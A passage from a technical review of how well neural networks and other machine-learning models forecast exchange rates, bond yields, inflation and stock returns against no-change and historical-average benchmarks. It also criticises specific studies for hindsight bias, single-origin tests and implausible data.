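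The choice of inputs is harder to defend as out-of-sample. The measure of global currency volatility comes from research published in 2012, the policy-uncertainty indices from 2016 and the geopolitical-risk index from 2022. Filippou and colleagues reply that the newspaper articles behind the indices were always public, and that including a broad set of predictors from the start guards against selecting ones that did well by chance. These are fair points, but economists learned from the 2008 crisis how badly the carry trade does in turbulent markets, and a forecaster in 1995 could not have used that knowledge to choose which products of predictors to include. The weights in the 2008 forecasts were estimated only from earlier data, but knowledge of the crisis may have influenced the model's design.

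The test period ends in September 2020 and the article dates from August 2026, so the same design could have been tested on nearly six more years of exchange rates. Those data would settle this better than argument, but they would not be decisive for a single currency, because with 70 months and a true R² of 1.86%, the Clark–West statistic would average only about 1.1.

### A Canadian test that no model passed

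Agyekum and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion for the Canadian dollar in 2026. They used only past exchange rates as inputs, tested their models on 18 months, and did not include a neural network. Their results are still relevant because their tree-based models are as flexible as a network. The ratios below are calculated from their published errors.

| Model | RMSE ratio, one month ahead |
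|---|---|
| Linear regression | 1.25 |
| Random forest | 1.28 |
| Three kinds of boosted trees | 1.42–1.49 |
| Exponential smoothing with a seasonal pattern | 1.95 |

Every model did worse than the no-change forecast, even though that forecast used the last monthly average, which is easier to beat than the last daily rate. This is unsurprising, since the models had fourteen inputs, were trained on fewer than a hundred months of data and predicted the level of the exchange rate rather than its change.

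Agyekum and colleagues state that linear regression significantly outperformed the random walk, with a Diebold–Mariano statistic of 3.06. By their definition, a positive statistic means a lower average squared error, but the regression's was 55% higher than the random walk's. The claim cannot be right, and the table of errors is the reliable source. They also report a "Theil U" of 0.0141 for the regression. This is the RMSE divided by the typical level of the exchange rate, and a reader who took it for a ratio of the two forecasts' RMSEs would wrongly conclude that the regression was far more accurate. On the same scale, the random walk scores 0.0114, which is better.

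The results of the two studies conflict less than their headlines imply. The Canadian dollar was one of the two currencies for which Filippou and colleagues found no significant gain, even with seventy predictors and 309 months. An 18-month test is also too short to detect an R² of 0.87%, and can only show that a badly overfitted model forecasts worse than the random walk.

Most of the other recent work that Agyekum and colleagues summarise is cautious. They report that Kılıç (2025) found only local and fragile gains from non-linear complexity, and that Aysun and Guldi (2026) found that machine-learning gains shrink under rolling tests and robustness checks. They also cite Lin, Liu and Vincent (2025), who improved tree-based forecasts by forcing them to match the direction of effects that economic theory predicts. This restriction limits how much the forecasts can vary, much like the penalties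 on a network's weights.

### Why a one-month gain says little about a year

How much the predictability at one month adds up over longer horizons depends on how long each predictor lasts. A volatility surprise is by construction a one-off event, so its product with the interest gap is little help in predicting the same product next month. If that product moves the exchange rate by 0.17% in the first month and then has no further effect, the twelve-month forecast also changes by only 0.17%, while the noise grows from 3% at one month to 10.4% at twelve.

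A gap in dividend yields can last for years. If its effect of 0.14% a month persisted for a year, it would add up to 1.7% and explain 2.6% of the variance of twelve-month changes, compared with 0.2% at one month. The inputs that matter most therefore differ between the one-month and twelve-month horizons.

If the average forecast, which has an R² of 1.86% at one month, predicted only the first month's change in exchange rates, its R² would fall to about 0.3% at six months and 0.15% at twelve. Gains that small could not be distinguished from zero.

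### Brazil, Russia, India and China

Besher, Panja and colleagues (2025), in *Neural ARFIMA model for forecasting BRIC exchange rates with long memory*, tested a network at horizons from one month to four years. They first fit a linear model in which the effects of shocks fade very slowly. A small network then forecasts the next month from the errors of that fit, past exchange rates and five economic variables, including oil prices and the gap in short-term interest rates. They average 1,000 such networks and feed forecasts back in to reach longer horizons. The data are monthly averages from January 1997 to October 2023, and they compare their method with sixteen other methods, including the no-change forecast.

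The next table gives the RMSE ratios that follow from their published errors.

| Currency | 1 month | 6 months | 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brazilian real | 0.02 | 0.63 | 0.38 |
| Russian rouble | 0.01 | 0.79 | 0.33 |
| Indian rupee | 0.03 | 0.30 | 2.46 |

Each of these impressive-looking results comes from a single forecast origin. The one-month result covers only the forecast for October 2023. The twelve-month result averages the errors of one forecast path, made in October 2022, over the following twelve months. It therefore mixes horizons from one to twelve months and cannot show how well the method forecasts twelve months ahead in general.

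The one-month errors are also too small to be credible evidence of skill. The network missed the real by 0.041%, the rouble by 0.043%, the rupee by 0.006% and the Chinese yuan by 0.005%. An unbiased forecast with a typical error of 3% lands within about 0.04% of the outcome roughly once in ninety attempts, and the network did so for the real and the rouble in the same month. The authors searched over 250 combinations of settings for each currency and horizon, and choosing the combination that came closest to the October figure would produce errors of about this size. They describe the search as cross-validation on the time series, which should use only earlier months, so the cause is unclear. Running the same program from fifty other forecast origins would show whether the accuracy is due to skill.

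The twelve-month test has only one forecast origin, so its results depend on what happened in that year. The rouble lost much of its value between late 2022 and October 2023, and the no-change forecast was off by 23% on average. Nine of the fifteen other rivals also beat it, including simple exponential smoothing. The rupee barely moved, and the no-change forecast was the most accurate of all seventeen methods, with an average error of 0.45%.

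Five of the rival models were ordinary neural networks trained on the exchange rates and, in most cases, the same economic variables. Across the three currencies and three horizons in the table, they beat the no-change forecast in 7 of 45 comparisons. One of them missed the rupee by about 70% at every horizon, which suggests that its training failed. Besher and colleagues attribute the weak results of deep networks to the small sample, which is a reasonable explanation given about 320 months of data per currency.

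### Excess returns at one and twelve months

In *Machine learning in foreign exchange*, a student poster submitted to the 2026 meeting of the American Finance Association, Yuan reports that neural networks beat the random walk at both one and twelve months. The target is the excess return on a currency, which is the change in the exchange rate plus the interest earned by holding it. The data cover 49 countries and are split into training and test periods at 2010. Yuan compares eight networks, with one to eight hidden layers, with linear regressions and tree-based models, and concludes that predictive power falls as the horizon grows.

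For excess returns, "random walk" can mean two things. If the exchange rate follows a random walk, the expected return is the gap between the two countries' interest rates. If the return itself follows one, the forecast is last month's return, which is far worse and easy to beat. Anyone comparing results needs to know which benchmark each study used.

The summary also hides how much the results vary with depth. In Yuan's pairwise Diebold–Mariano tests, these networks did better than the random walk:

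| Horizon | Networks ahead of the random walk | Networks behind it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 3, 6 and 7 layers | 1, 2, 4, 5 and 8 layers |
| 12 months | 2, 5 and 8 layers | 1, 3, 4, 6 and 7 layers |

No network depth won at both horizons. If some depths suited currency markets better, one would expect a pattern, such as deeper networks winning throughout. The three wins at each horizon are scattered, and each winner was picked from eight networks after the test errors were known, so the wins look more like luck.

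The errors also seem too large. The mean squared errors imply a value close to 1 for the random walk at one month. For log returns, that is an RMSE of about 100 percentage points in a month, when major currencies typically move by about 3%. Yuan's data include a monthly log return of 4.7, a gain of more than a hundredfold, which suggests a faulty quotation or a currency reform that the data do not adjust for. Squaring gives such values so much weight that a few of them probably determine the result of every comparison in the test.

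The test statistics and the correlations between forecasts and outcomes are also too high to describe ordinary currency returns. Many of the test statistics are in the hundreds, and one comparison with the random walk gives 443. With 186 test months, from 2010 to mid-2025, a value that large would require the average monthly difference in squared error to be more than thirty times its standard deviation. The correlations reach 0.93, which would mean an R² of 86% for correctly scaled forecasts.

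The evidence that networks forecast less well at longer horizons is also weaker than it seems. The best correlation for a network was 0.89 at one month and 0.56 at twelve, but the lowest squared error of any network came at twelve months. The study is therefore poor evidence for or against networks at either horizon. Yuan also lists other work on exchange rates, including Pfahler (2021), who reported large gains from networks and boosted trees.

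### The older dispute about long horizons

Economists had already argued for years about whether exchange rates become more predictable at longer horizons, using linear regressions. Nelson Mark (1995), in *Exchange Rates and Fundamentals: Evidence on Long-Horizon Predictability*, estimated

s(t+k) − s(t) = a(k) + b(k) · [v(t) − s(t)] + error

where s is the logarithm of the exchange rate and v is the value that money supplies and incomes imply for it. If the rate is below v, it should rise towards it. The slope b(k) and the R² both increased with the horizon k, and the forecasts generally beat the driftless random walk at the longer horizons, which ran to four years. Filippou and colleagues still cite the article among the evidence that exchange rates are predictable at long horizons.

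In *Exchange Rates and Monetary Fundamentals: What Do We Learn from Long-Horizon Regressions?*, Lutz Kilian (1999) re-examined the result. As in the original study, he judged significance by simulating many histories in which the exchange rate is unpredictable and checking how often they produced a slope as large as the one estimated from the real data. Using a different simulation method, he found some evidence of predictability but no evidence that it increases with the horizon.

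Jeremy Berkowitz and Lorenzo Giorgianni (2001), in *Long-Horizon Exchange Rate Predictability?*, questioned the assumption in Mark's simulated histories that the gap between the exchange rate and its fundamental value eventually closes. If the gap need not close, chance alone produces larger slopes, and the evidence for predictability weakens.

A simple case shows why a rising slope proves so little. Suppose that v is constant and that the gap shrinks by 2% a month, so that a share ρ = 0.98 of it remains. Then

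b(k) = 1 − ρᵏ  and  R² = (1 − ρᵏ)/2

| Horizon | Slope b(k) | R² |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 0.02 | 1.0% |
| 6 months | 0.11 | 5.7% |
| 12 months | 0.22 | 10.8% |

R² is ten times higher at twelve months than at one, although the only relation in this economy is the small monthly pull. The long-horizon regression adds no information to the one-month regression. Kilian argued this, and it agrees with the arithmetic of significance tests, since a longer horizon raises the predictable share and cuts the number of separate periods by about as much.

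The same pattern appears when nothing pulls the exchange rate toward an average. A random walk in a finite sample always seems to return to its average, because the average is calculated from that sample. If a forecaster regresses a random walk on its own last value and a constant, the estimated coefficient on the last value, ρ, averages about 1 − 5.3/T for T observations. With 25 years of monthly data, that is 0.982. The regression then implies that 10% of any gap from the average closes in six months and 19% in twelve, although a random walk has no tendency to close the gap.

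### What the dispute implies for a network

A network trained on the same finite samples will learn the same false pull if its inputs include the level of the exchange rate or its distance from some fundamental value. The resulting forecast error grows with the horizon. Suppose a currency with monthly changes of 3% is typically 15% away from its average, and the network has learned the pull above. The pull would put its forecasts off by about 0.27% at one month and 2.9% at twelve, giving an expected R² of −0.8% and about −8%, respectively.

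A network can do worse than the regression because it can also add curves to the false relation to fit the few long swings in the training data. The dollar's rise to early 1985 and its later fall are one such swing, and thirty years of data contain only a handful. A fit that explains 30% of the variance of twelve-month changes in training can therefore be due entirely to chance.

The remedy is to repeat the test on simulated random walks that is used to detect leaks, this time with the real predictors. Any predictor that contains the exchange rate, such as its gap from a fundamental value, has to be recalculated from the simulated rate. The share of simulated histories in which the network scores at least as well as it did on the real data estimates the chance of such a result when the exchange rate is unpredictable. Berkowitz and Giorgianni's point applies here too, because a simulation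 in which the gaps always close would test a different hypothesis.

The linear-model results of Cheung, Chinn and Garcia-Pascual and of the Reserve Bank of Australia paper also give little reason to expect much at one year. The best hope for a network is the non-linear pattern that Kilian and Mark Taylor studied, in which the exchange rate drifts freely near its fundamental value and is pulled back only when it is far away. Such large deviations are rare, so there are few examples for training or testing.

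### The results by horizon

In these studies, only Filippou and colleagues tested a network on enough months, with believable errors, to support a claim. Their claim holds for one-month forecasts of the dollar. At six and twelve months, the published wins over the no-change forecast come from a single forecast origin or from data with impossible returns, so they don't settle whether a network can beat it.

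| Horizon | Study | Test | Result against no change | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | Kuan and Liu | 5 currencies, 50 to 150 days | No significant difference in squared error | Short test in a period of rising dollar |
| 1 month | Filippou and colleagues | 10 currencies, 3,029 forecasts | Network's RMSE ratio 0.991 | Inputs chosen with hindsight, and weaker without the dollar as base |
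| 1 month | Agyekum and colleagues | Canadian dollar, 18 forecasts | RMSE ratios of 1.25 to 1.95 | No network, and little training data |
| 1 month | Besher and colleagues | 4 currencies, one forecast each | RMSE ratios of 0.01 to 0.04 | One month, with implausibly small errors |
| 1 month | Yuan | Excess returns in 49 countries | 3 of 8 networks ahead | Impossible returns in the data |
| 6 months | Besher and colleagues | Real, rouble and rupee, one origin each | RMSE ratios of 0.30 to 0.79 | Averages over months one to six of one path |
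| 12 months | Besher and colleagues | Real, rouble and rupee, one origin each | RMSE ratios of 0.33, 0.38 and 2.46 | Averages over months one to twelve of one path |
| 12 months | Yuan | Excess returns in 49 countries | 3 of 8 networks ahead, none of which won at one month | Impossible returns in the data |

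## Results for interest rates, inflation and stock returns

Exchange rates are hard to forecast because very little of their next change depends on anything known today. Interest rates and inflation tend to drift back towards an average, some within months and others over many years, so their current values help predict their next change. Stock returns go back to their average almost at once, since a high return this month hardly makes a high one next month more likely.

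### How the speed of return limits the gain

Suppose that a series has a stable average and a variance of σ², and that values h months apart have a correlation of r. The expected squared errors of three simple forecasts are

no change: 2(1 − r)σ²

historical average: σ²

average plus r times the current distance from it: (1 − r²)σ²

The last is the best linear forecast from the current value alone. If the series closes the same share of the gap every month, r equals ρʰ, where ρ is the correlation between neighbouring months. The lowest RMSE ratios that this forecast can reach are then:

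| ρ | Against no change, 1 month | 6 months | 12 months | Against the average, 1 month | 6 months | 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.90 | 0.97 | 0.88 | 0.80 | 0.44 | 0.85 | 0.96 |
| 0.98 | 0.995 | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.20 | 0.46 | 0.62 |

Every result below depends on whether the researchers compared their forecasts with the historical average or with a no-change forecast, which repeats the last value. If returns are unpredictable, forecasting their average beats repeating last month's return by 29%. A forecast of a slow-moving series can be much better than the historical average but only 6% better than no change.

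### Bond yields

A bond's yield is the annual return from buying it today and holding it until it is repaid. Even when markets price bonds efficiently, changes in short-term rates can be more predictable than changes in exchange rates. If everyone expects the central bank to raise its rate over the next year, two-year yields already include the rise, and nobody can profit from knowing about it. A long-term yield is the average of expected short-term rates over many years plus a risk premium, so it should behave more like a random walk.

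In 2006 Francis Diebold, co-inventor of the Diebold–Mariano test, and Canlin Li published a comparison that later researchers often start from. Each month they summarised the yields on American government bonds of 17 maturities, from three months to ten years, with three numbers:

y(τ) = β₁ + β₂ · (1 − e^(−λτ))/(λτ) + β₃ · [(1 − e^(−λτ))/(λτ) − e^(−λτ)]

Here τ is the maturity in months, and they fixed λ at 0.0609. A rise in β₁ lifts all yields equally, β₂ mainly moves short-term yields, and β₃ mainly moves two- to three-year yields. To forecast h months ahead, they regressed each β on its own value h months earlier and put the three forecasts back into the formula. They used data starting in January 1985, re-estimated every month, and tested the forecasts from January 1994 to December 2000.

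The table gives the ratio of each model's RMSE to that of a no-change forecast, calculated from the published errors. The last two columns show two alternative models at twelve months. The simpler one regresses each yield on its own past value, and the more complicated one lets each of the three numbers depend on all three.

| Maturity | No-change RMSE, 12 months (points) | 1 month | 6 months | 12 months | Yield on its own past, 12 months | Three numbers on one another, 12 months |
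|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.02 | 0.98 | 0.85 | 0.73 | 0.83 | 1.08 |
| 1 year | 1.20 | 0.98 | 0.86 | 0.70 | 0.81 | 1.08 |
| 3 years | 1.24 | 1.00 | 0.85 | 0.74 | 0.81 | 1.13 |
| 5 years | 1.19 | 1.06 | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.85 | 1.16 |
| 10 years | 1.05 | 1.02 | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.98 | 1.22 |

At a one-month horizon, the model and the no-change forecast were about equally accurate, and none of the differences was significant. At twelve months, the model was more accurate at every maturity, and the difference was significant at the 10% level for the three-month, one-year and three-year maturities. The version with more coefficients was always less accurate than the no-change forecast, although it contains the first model as a special case.

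The twelve-month gains probably won't last. Across the whole sample, yields twelve months apart had correlations of 0.45 to 0.57, which by the formula above allow an RMSE ratio of 0.85 to 0.89. The regression of each yield on its own past did better than that at maturities up to three years, so the test years must have suited models in which yields return to their average. Seven years of data also contain only six separate twelve-month spans.

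After 2000, yields kept falling, and expecting them to return to their past average made forecasts worse. The ten-year yield averaged 7.25% in Diebold and Li's sample, and about half of any gap from that average closed within a year. A forecaster who kept those estimates when the yield stood at 4% would have predicted a rise of 1.7 points over the next year. If the yield then stayed at 4%, the error would have been well above the typical no-change error. Later work fits this. *Forecasting Government Bond Yields with Large Bayesian VARs* describes a system of regressions that pulls its many coefficients towards values chosen in advance. Its forecasts beat the random walk systematically but by small margins, which shrank over time.

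The remaining predictability seems to be in short-term rates. Freire and Riva, in *Asymmetric Violations of the Spanning Hypothesis*, combined machine learning and a large economic dataset with a Diebold–Li type model, and found that all the predictability came from shorter rates. This agrees with the argument that long yields already include expectations about short ones.

### A network on the central bank's rate

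Chen and Wang (2026), in *From Vector Autoregressions to AI-based Time Series Forecasting*, tested small transformers, networks that weight past dates according to the data in the input window. They forecast monthly US consumer price inflation, growth in industrial production and the federal funds rate, which the central bank steers. They chose the models' settings using forecasts made from the end of 2014 to the end of 2018, then tested the models on outcomes from 2020 to 2024, with 60 forecasts one month ahead, 55 six months ahead and 49 twelve months ahead.

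One transformer forecast the change from the latest value, and the other forecast the level directly. The second read the past year by year and came out of a search over 192 configurations. A lasso regression was the linear rival. These are the RMSEs, in percentage points:

| Series | Horizon | Lasso | Transformer forecasting changes | Transformer forecasting levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federal funds rate | 1 month | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.63 |
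| | 6 months | 1.16 | 0.97 | 1.44 |
| | 12 months | 1.91 | 1.69 | 2.23 |
| Inflation, annualised | 1 month | 3.37 | 3.68 | 3.33 |
| | 6 months | 3.63 | 4.52 | 3.54 |
| | 12 months | 4.15 | 5.22 | 4.20 |

For the interest rate, the network that forecast changes was clearly better than the one that forecast levels, whose error was two and a half times as large one month ahead.

For inflation, the order reversed. A single month's inflation rate is noisy, and a forecast that starts from it includes that noise. The lasso also forecast changes, but it apparently learned to cancel most of the latest value, while the network canceled only part of it. The advice to forecast changes therefore holds for series close to a random walk, but an average of recent months is a better starting point for a noisy monthly rate.

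Chen and Wang also averaged the ratio of each model's RMSE to that of the no-change forecast over all three series and four horizons. The average was 0.80 for the lasso, 0.93 for the transformer that forecasts changes and 0.99 for the one that forecasts levels. These averages can't show whether any model beat the no-change forecast on the interest rate, because the other two series are noisy monthly growth rates, for which the no-change forecast is easy to beat. The test period also covers only one interest rate cycle, and Chen and Wang had already seen the results for those years when they added the network that forecasts levels.

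### Returns on bonds

The one-year excess returns that Bianchi and colleagues forecast follow directly from yields. For a bond with n years to run,

excess return = [y(n) − y(1)] − (n − 1) · [y′(n−1) − y(n)]

where y(n) is today's yield on an n-year bond and y′ is a yield one year later. The first bracket is the extra income and the second is the effect of the change in price.

The usual benchmark for forecasts of excess bond returns is the historical average of those returns. *Sequential Learning and Economic Benefits from Dynamic Term Structure Models* (2022) explains that this average would be the best forecast if, as one theory holds, the reward for holding longer bonds never changed. A random walk in yields gives a different forecast. Suppose one-year, four-year and five-year yields are 3%, 3.8% and 4%. If they stay the same for a year, the five-year bond earns 1% more income than the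 one-year bond and gains another 4 × 0.2% = 0.8% in price as it becomes a four-year bond. The no-change forecast of its excess return is therefore 1.8%, whatever the historical average. An R² of 10% against the historical average doesn't show whether a network would have beaten the no-change forecast.

Even after the correction for look-ahead, the networks of Bianchi and colleagues beat linear regression, but newer regressions have matched them. Hoogteijling and colleagues summarised American yields at maturities of one to ten years with Diebold and Li's three factors, level, slope and curvature, but computed them from one-year changes in yields instead of the yields themselves. Their data began in August 1971, and the test ran from January 1990 to December 2018. Regressions on these factors had an out-of-sample R², measured against the historical average, of 14.4% for ten-year bonds and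 20.4% for four-year bonds. Regressions on the factors computed from yields themselves had a strongly negative R² at every maturity.

Most of the predictive power came from the change in the slope of the yield curve. When the central bank cuts its rate in a recession, short yields fall faster than long ones, and bond returns then tend to be high.

For most maturities these regressions were significantly more accurate than the neural networks, including when both also received economic data. The networks improved when they too received changes in forward rates, the rates for future loans that today's yields imply. They also handled the drifting levels better than regressions did. So part of the networks' earlier advantage arose because researchers had given the linear models poor inputs. Hoogteijling and colleagues chose their factors after other economists had published results for much of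 the same period, so their test is not fully out-of-sample.

Verma, Ramirez General and Ndzonde Fonkou (2026), in *Deep Learning Forecasting of the U.S. Aggregate Bond Index*, found that at short horizons accuracy depended more on how they transformed the index than on the network's design. Networks that first turned the series into an image had a negative R² on all three versions of the data.

### Inflation and the twelve-month benchmark

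Inflation has its own version of the random walk. Andrew Atkeson and Lee Ohanian proposed in 2001 that the forecast of inflation over the next twelve months should be inflation over the last twelve:

forecast = (1/12) · [π(t) + π(t−1) + … + π(t−11)]

where π is the monthly rate. Their benchmark generally beat models that predict inflation from unemployment, as *Forecasting UK Consumer Price Inflation with RaGNAR* (2025) recounts. It was particularly strong in the United States after 1984, according to *LLM-Powered CPI Prediction Inference with Online Text Time Series* (2025). In those years inflation was low and steady, so there was little movement in it to predict.

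A forecast equal to last month's rate is a much weaker benchmark. Suppose that monthly inflation is a constant plus independent noise with variance s². When the target is average inflation over the next year, the expected squared errors are

last month's rate: s² · (1 + 1/12)

last twelve months: s² · (1/12 + 1/12)

The second has an RMSE 61% lower, so a network could halve the RMSE of a "random walk" forecast of annual inflation and still be less accurate than a simple average. The length of the average also needs to be stated, because with monthly data a four-month average keeps three times as much noise variance as a twelve-month one. The UK study uses one-period and four-period versions, and *BiHRNN* (2025), which presents a recurrent network for consumer prices, leaves the length as a setting.

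The following recent results all come from learned models, though only the first is a neural network.

*Deep-π\** (2026) uses a network to estimate trend inflation, the rate at which inflation would settle once temporary shocks pass. Across 36 forecast dates, its two versions had RMSEs for average inflation over the next twelve months that were 24% to 26% below the random walk's and 15% to 18% below those of a standard statistical model that separates trend from noise. An ordinary regression on the last twelve monthly rates beat the network by 4% to 7%, but the difference was not significant. The network gained on that regression while inflation was rising from 2021 to mid-2022, then lost part of the gain in the following months. Because the forecasts overlap, the three years contain only about three separate outcomes, all from the most unusual period of inflation in decades.

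*Sequentially valid inference for probabilistic inflation forecasts* (2026) covers forecasts for the United States and the euro area one, three, six and twelve months ahead. At one and three months, the most accurate method was a simple extension of the random walk, a regression that predicts the next change in inflation from the previous one. A random forest was competitive at six and twelve months but less accurate at the shorter horizons. The no-change forecast did surprisingly well in both regions.

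*Forecasting Inflation with Microdata* (2026) applies an adaptive machine-learning method to the prices of individual products and compares its forecasts with those of a seasonal regression on past inflation. Before 2020 the method was less accurate at all 24 monthly horizons. After 2020 it was more accurate at 23 of them, by about 40% at the longest. It predicted the gradual decline of inflation in 2023 and 2024, while the seasonal regression predicted that high inflation would persist. At the end of the sample, when inflation was calmer, the simple regression was again more accurate.

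In these studies, the gain over a simple rival is roughly zero in calm years and substantial in one episode. The differences are even smaller against a well-chosen linear model. In Chen and Wang's inflation test, the better network beat the lasso by 1% at one month and 2.5% at six months, but lost by 1% at twelve. Even linear models have trouble in Britain, where, according to the UK study, recent work, including Ben Bernanke's in 2024, struggled to beat a regression on the last two observations.

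### Returns on individual shares

The historical average return is a sensible benchmark for a share index because 54 months of data are enough to estimate it usefully. A single company's share needs far more data. If its monthly returns have a standard deviation of 12% and a true average of 1%, the historical average is expected to beat a forecast of zero only with more than (12/1)² = 144 months of data. With 60 months, the historical average's expected squared error is about 1% larger than the zero forecast's. Researchers who forecast individual shares therefore use zero as the benchmark.

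Shihao Gu, Bryan Kelly and Dacheng Xiu published an influential study of machine learning for share returns in 2020. They used nearly 30,000 American shares from 1957 to 2016 and kept the last thirty years for testing. A network with three hidden layers had a monthly out-of-sample R² of 0.40% relative to a forecast of zero, which is an RMSE ratio of 0.998. An ordinary regression on all of the more than 900 predictors had an R² of −3.46%. Using each share's historical average as the benchmark instead of zero would have raised every method's R² by about three percentage points, several times the network's gain over zero.

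An improvement of 0.2% in RMSE is useful to an investor who can apply the forecasts to thousands of stocks each month. Some portfolios that bought the stocks with the highest forecasts and sold those with the lowest had Sharpe ratios of around 2. But Doron Avramov, Si Cheng and Lior Metzker reported in 2023 that profits from deep-learning forecasts fell considerably when they excluded very small and financially distressed companies, and fell again after trading costs.

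The choice of inputs also involves hindsight, as it did for exchange rates, because many of the predictors come from published studies that found they worked. The documentation of the *Financial Time Series Forecasting Repository* (FTSFR), an open forecasting project, cites research in which such predictors kept only 54% of their original strength outside the original sample, and 32% of them became insignificant. A test period that overlaps the original samples will therefore overstate how well a network would have done using only what was known at the time.

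### The Office of Financial Research benchmark

The same project led to the broadest comparison so far. In *An Open Benchmark for Evaluating Time Series Forecasting Methods across Financial Markets*, Bejarano, Desai and colleagues (2026) ran about a dozen methods on each of 25 datasets. They cleaned each dataset the way the leading study of that market had, so that differences in the scores come from the methods. Every method used only the past values of the series it forecast.

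The datasets include returns on shares, corporate bonds, government bonds, currencies, commodities, options and credit default swaps, which insure against a borrower's failure to pay. Five datasets contain basis spreads, the gaps between two prices that should be nearly equal, such as the price of a Treasury bond and the price implied by its futures contract. The rest include bank cash holdings, bank leverage and government yields.

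The benchmark is the historical average. The working paper illustrates its forecasts with a chart of 12-step forecasts, where a step is one observation, so 12 steps are a year for monthly data and about two and a half weeks for daily data. The Office's summary, Office of Financial Research's *Do Deep Learning Methods Improve Financial Forecasts?* (2026), gives one score per family of methods and does not separate horizons. The R² and MASE figures are:

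| Series | Family | Median R² | Mean R² | Median MASE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Returns (12 datasets) | Historical average | 0 | 0 | 0.75 |
| | Classical statistical | −0.04 | −0.08 | 0.83 |
| | Hybrid | −0.03 | −0.35 | 0.81 |
| | Deep learning | −0.03 | −0.26 | 0.73 |
| Basis spreads (5) | Historical average | 0 | 0 | 1.78 |
| | Classical statistical | 0.57 | 0.43 | 0.69 |
| | Hybrid | 0.62 | 0.55 | 0.47 |
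| | Deep learning | 0.62 | 0.54 | 0.49 |
| Banks, yields and others (8) | Historical average | 0 | 0 | 1.82 |
| | Classical statistical | 0.03 | 0.26 | 0.82 |
| | Hybrid | 0.10 | 0.32 | 0.79 |
| | Deep learning | 0.04 | 0.12 | 0.81 |

No model family had a positive median or mean R² on stock returns. Deep learning's mean R² was −0.26 because some networks did very badly on some datasets, but the typical network's R² was only slightly negative. Deep learning had a slightly lower median MASE than the historical average, so the typical network was at least as accurate by absolute error. On pure noise, the historical average should have a MASE of 1/√2 ≈ 0.71 if errors are scaled by the average absolute change from one observation to the next. Its measured MASE of 0.75 is close to that, as expected if past returns barely help predict future ones.

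This result shows that past returns alone give a network almost no useful information for forecasting. It doesn't contradict Gu, Kelly and Xiu, whose networks used hundreds of facts about each company.

The gains on basis spreads are large, but they are measured against the historical average, which is a weak benchmark for a series that moves slowly. Suppose a spread closes a steady share of its gap from the average each period, and the best forecast has an R² of 0.62 against the average. The correlation r between successive values is then 0.79, and a no-change forecast has an R² of 2r − 1 = 0.58. The best forecast's RMSE would be only 5% lower than that of the no-change forecast. The published scores do not include a no-change forecast, so this is only a possibility.

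The margin over simpler methods is also modest. Classical methods already had a median R² of 0.57 on these spreads, although the Office's summary describes a doubling of predictive accuracy. Judging by the medians, deep learning's RMSE was about 7% lower than theirs, but the gap on any one dataset may differ. In the working paper's chart, the 12-step forecasts of the Treasury futures spread diverge from one another and from what happened, whereas those of bank cash holdings stay close to the actual path.

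According to the summary's text, deep learning had the best median accuracy for the bank indicators and other series, but the summary's table shows the hybrid methods as best. The hybrid methods also had the highest mean R².

### Why networks win on some series

The Office attributes the success in forecasting spreads to recurring patterns, such as the funding pressure at the end of each quarter. Banks report their balance sheets then and hold back from the trades that would close the spread. Other investors may know that a spread will widen but lack the funding to act on it, so the pattern survives, whereas traders would eliminate a predictable rise in a currency.

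A pattern that repeats is also much easier to learn. Suppose a spread widens by 0.10 percentage points at every quarter-end, and its other movements have a standard deviation of 0.10 points. After ten years, or 40 quarter-ends, a forecaster can estimate the effect with a standard error of 0.016 points. If a currency has an expected monthly change of 0.3% in some recurring condition and noise with a standard deviation of 3%, 40 such months give a standard error of 0.47%, which is larger than the effect. The standard error falls to the size of the effect after one quarter-end for the spread and 100 such months for the currency.

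Training on many related series helps in the same way. According to the project's documentation, the gains on spreads and bank indicators came from models trained on many series at once, where the same quarter-end appears in dozens of spreads. Pooling returns helps less because their past values share hardly any pattern.

A neural network has an advantage over a regression when the relation being forecast is nonlinear or changes with conditions, and the data contain enough examples of it. A large predictable part is not enough on its own. Yields and bond returns have had predictable parts, but three well-chosen factors captured them as well as a network did, or better. Quarter-end jumps may meet both requirements, since their size can depend on how scarce funding already is. The inflation of 2021 to 2024 met only the first. Product-level prices carried information that a regression on past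 inflation lacked, but one surge and one decline are too few to tell whether the same model would forecast best in the next episode.

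## Results for pretrained time-series models

A monthly currency series has a few hundred observations, too few to train a large network. A pretrained time-series model avoids this problem because its developers have already trained it on many other series. In zero-shot forecasting, the user supplies the recent history of a new series and gets a forecast without estimating anything. The user can also continue the training on the new data, which is called fine-tuning.

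### How the models work

The best-known families are Chronos from Amazon, TimesFM from Google and Moirai from Salesforce. *Forecasting Realized Volatility with Time Series Foundation Models* (Brini, 2026) explains how they differ. The original Chronos sorts the values of a series into bins and predicts the next bin much as a language model predicts the next word. To forecast further ahead, it feeds each prediction back in as input. TimesFM processes the history in short blocks called patches. Moirai can take several series at once, and its first version gives a full distribution of outcomes.

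Ebrahim, Ali and El-Kotory (2026), in *Foundation or Formula?*, describe TimesFM-3, which Google released on 31 August 2026. The model has 330 million weights and was trained on more than a trillion observations, including Wikipedia page views, Google search volumes and artificial series. Each patch covers 32 observations, so ten years of monthly data fill fewer than four patches.

Because zero-shot forecasting estimates nothing from the new series, it avoids the estimation error that makes a regression on a short history lose to the no-change forecast. But the weights reflect patterns in other series, and an exchange rate may not follow them. If the changes that the model forecasts average zero and are unrelated to the actual changes, then

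RMSE ratio = √(1 + q²)

where q is the standard deviation of the forecast changes divided by that of the actual changes. Forecasts that move a fifth as much as the series give a ratio of 1.02, and forecasts that move half as much give 1.12.

Rob Hyndman, a statistician who writes widely used forecasting software and textbooks, thinks pretrained time-series models have changed how organisations produce forecasts but have not been shown to be more accurate in general. In *Evaluating time series foundation model claims* (2026), he repeats Christoph Bergmeir's criticism that developers often compare their models with poorly tuned statistical methods, or with none.

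### When the test series was in the training data

A walk-forward test requires that a model's weights depend only on data from before the forecast origin. A model released in 2025 and tested on 2015 data breaks this rule if its training data included the test series.

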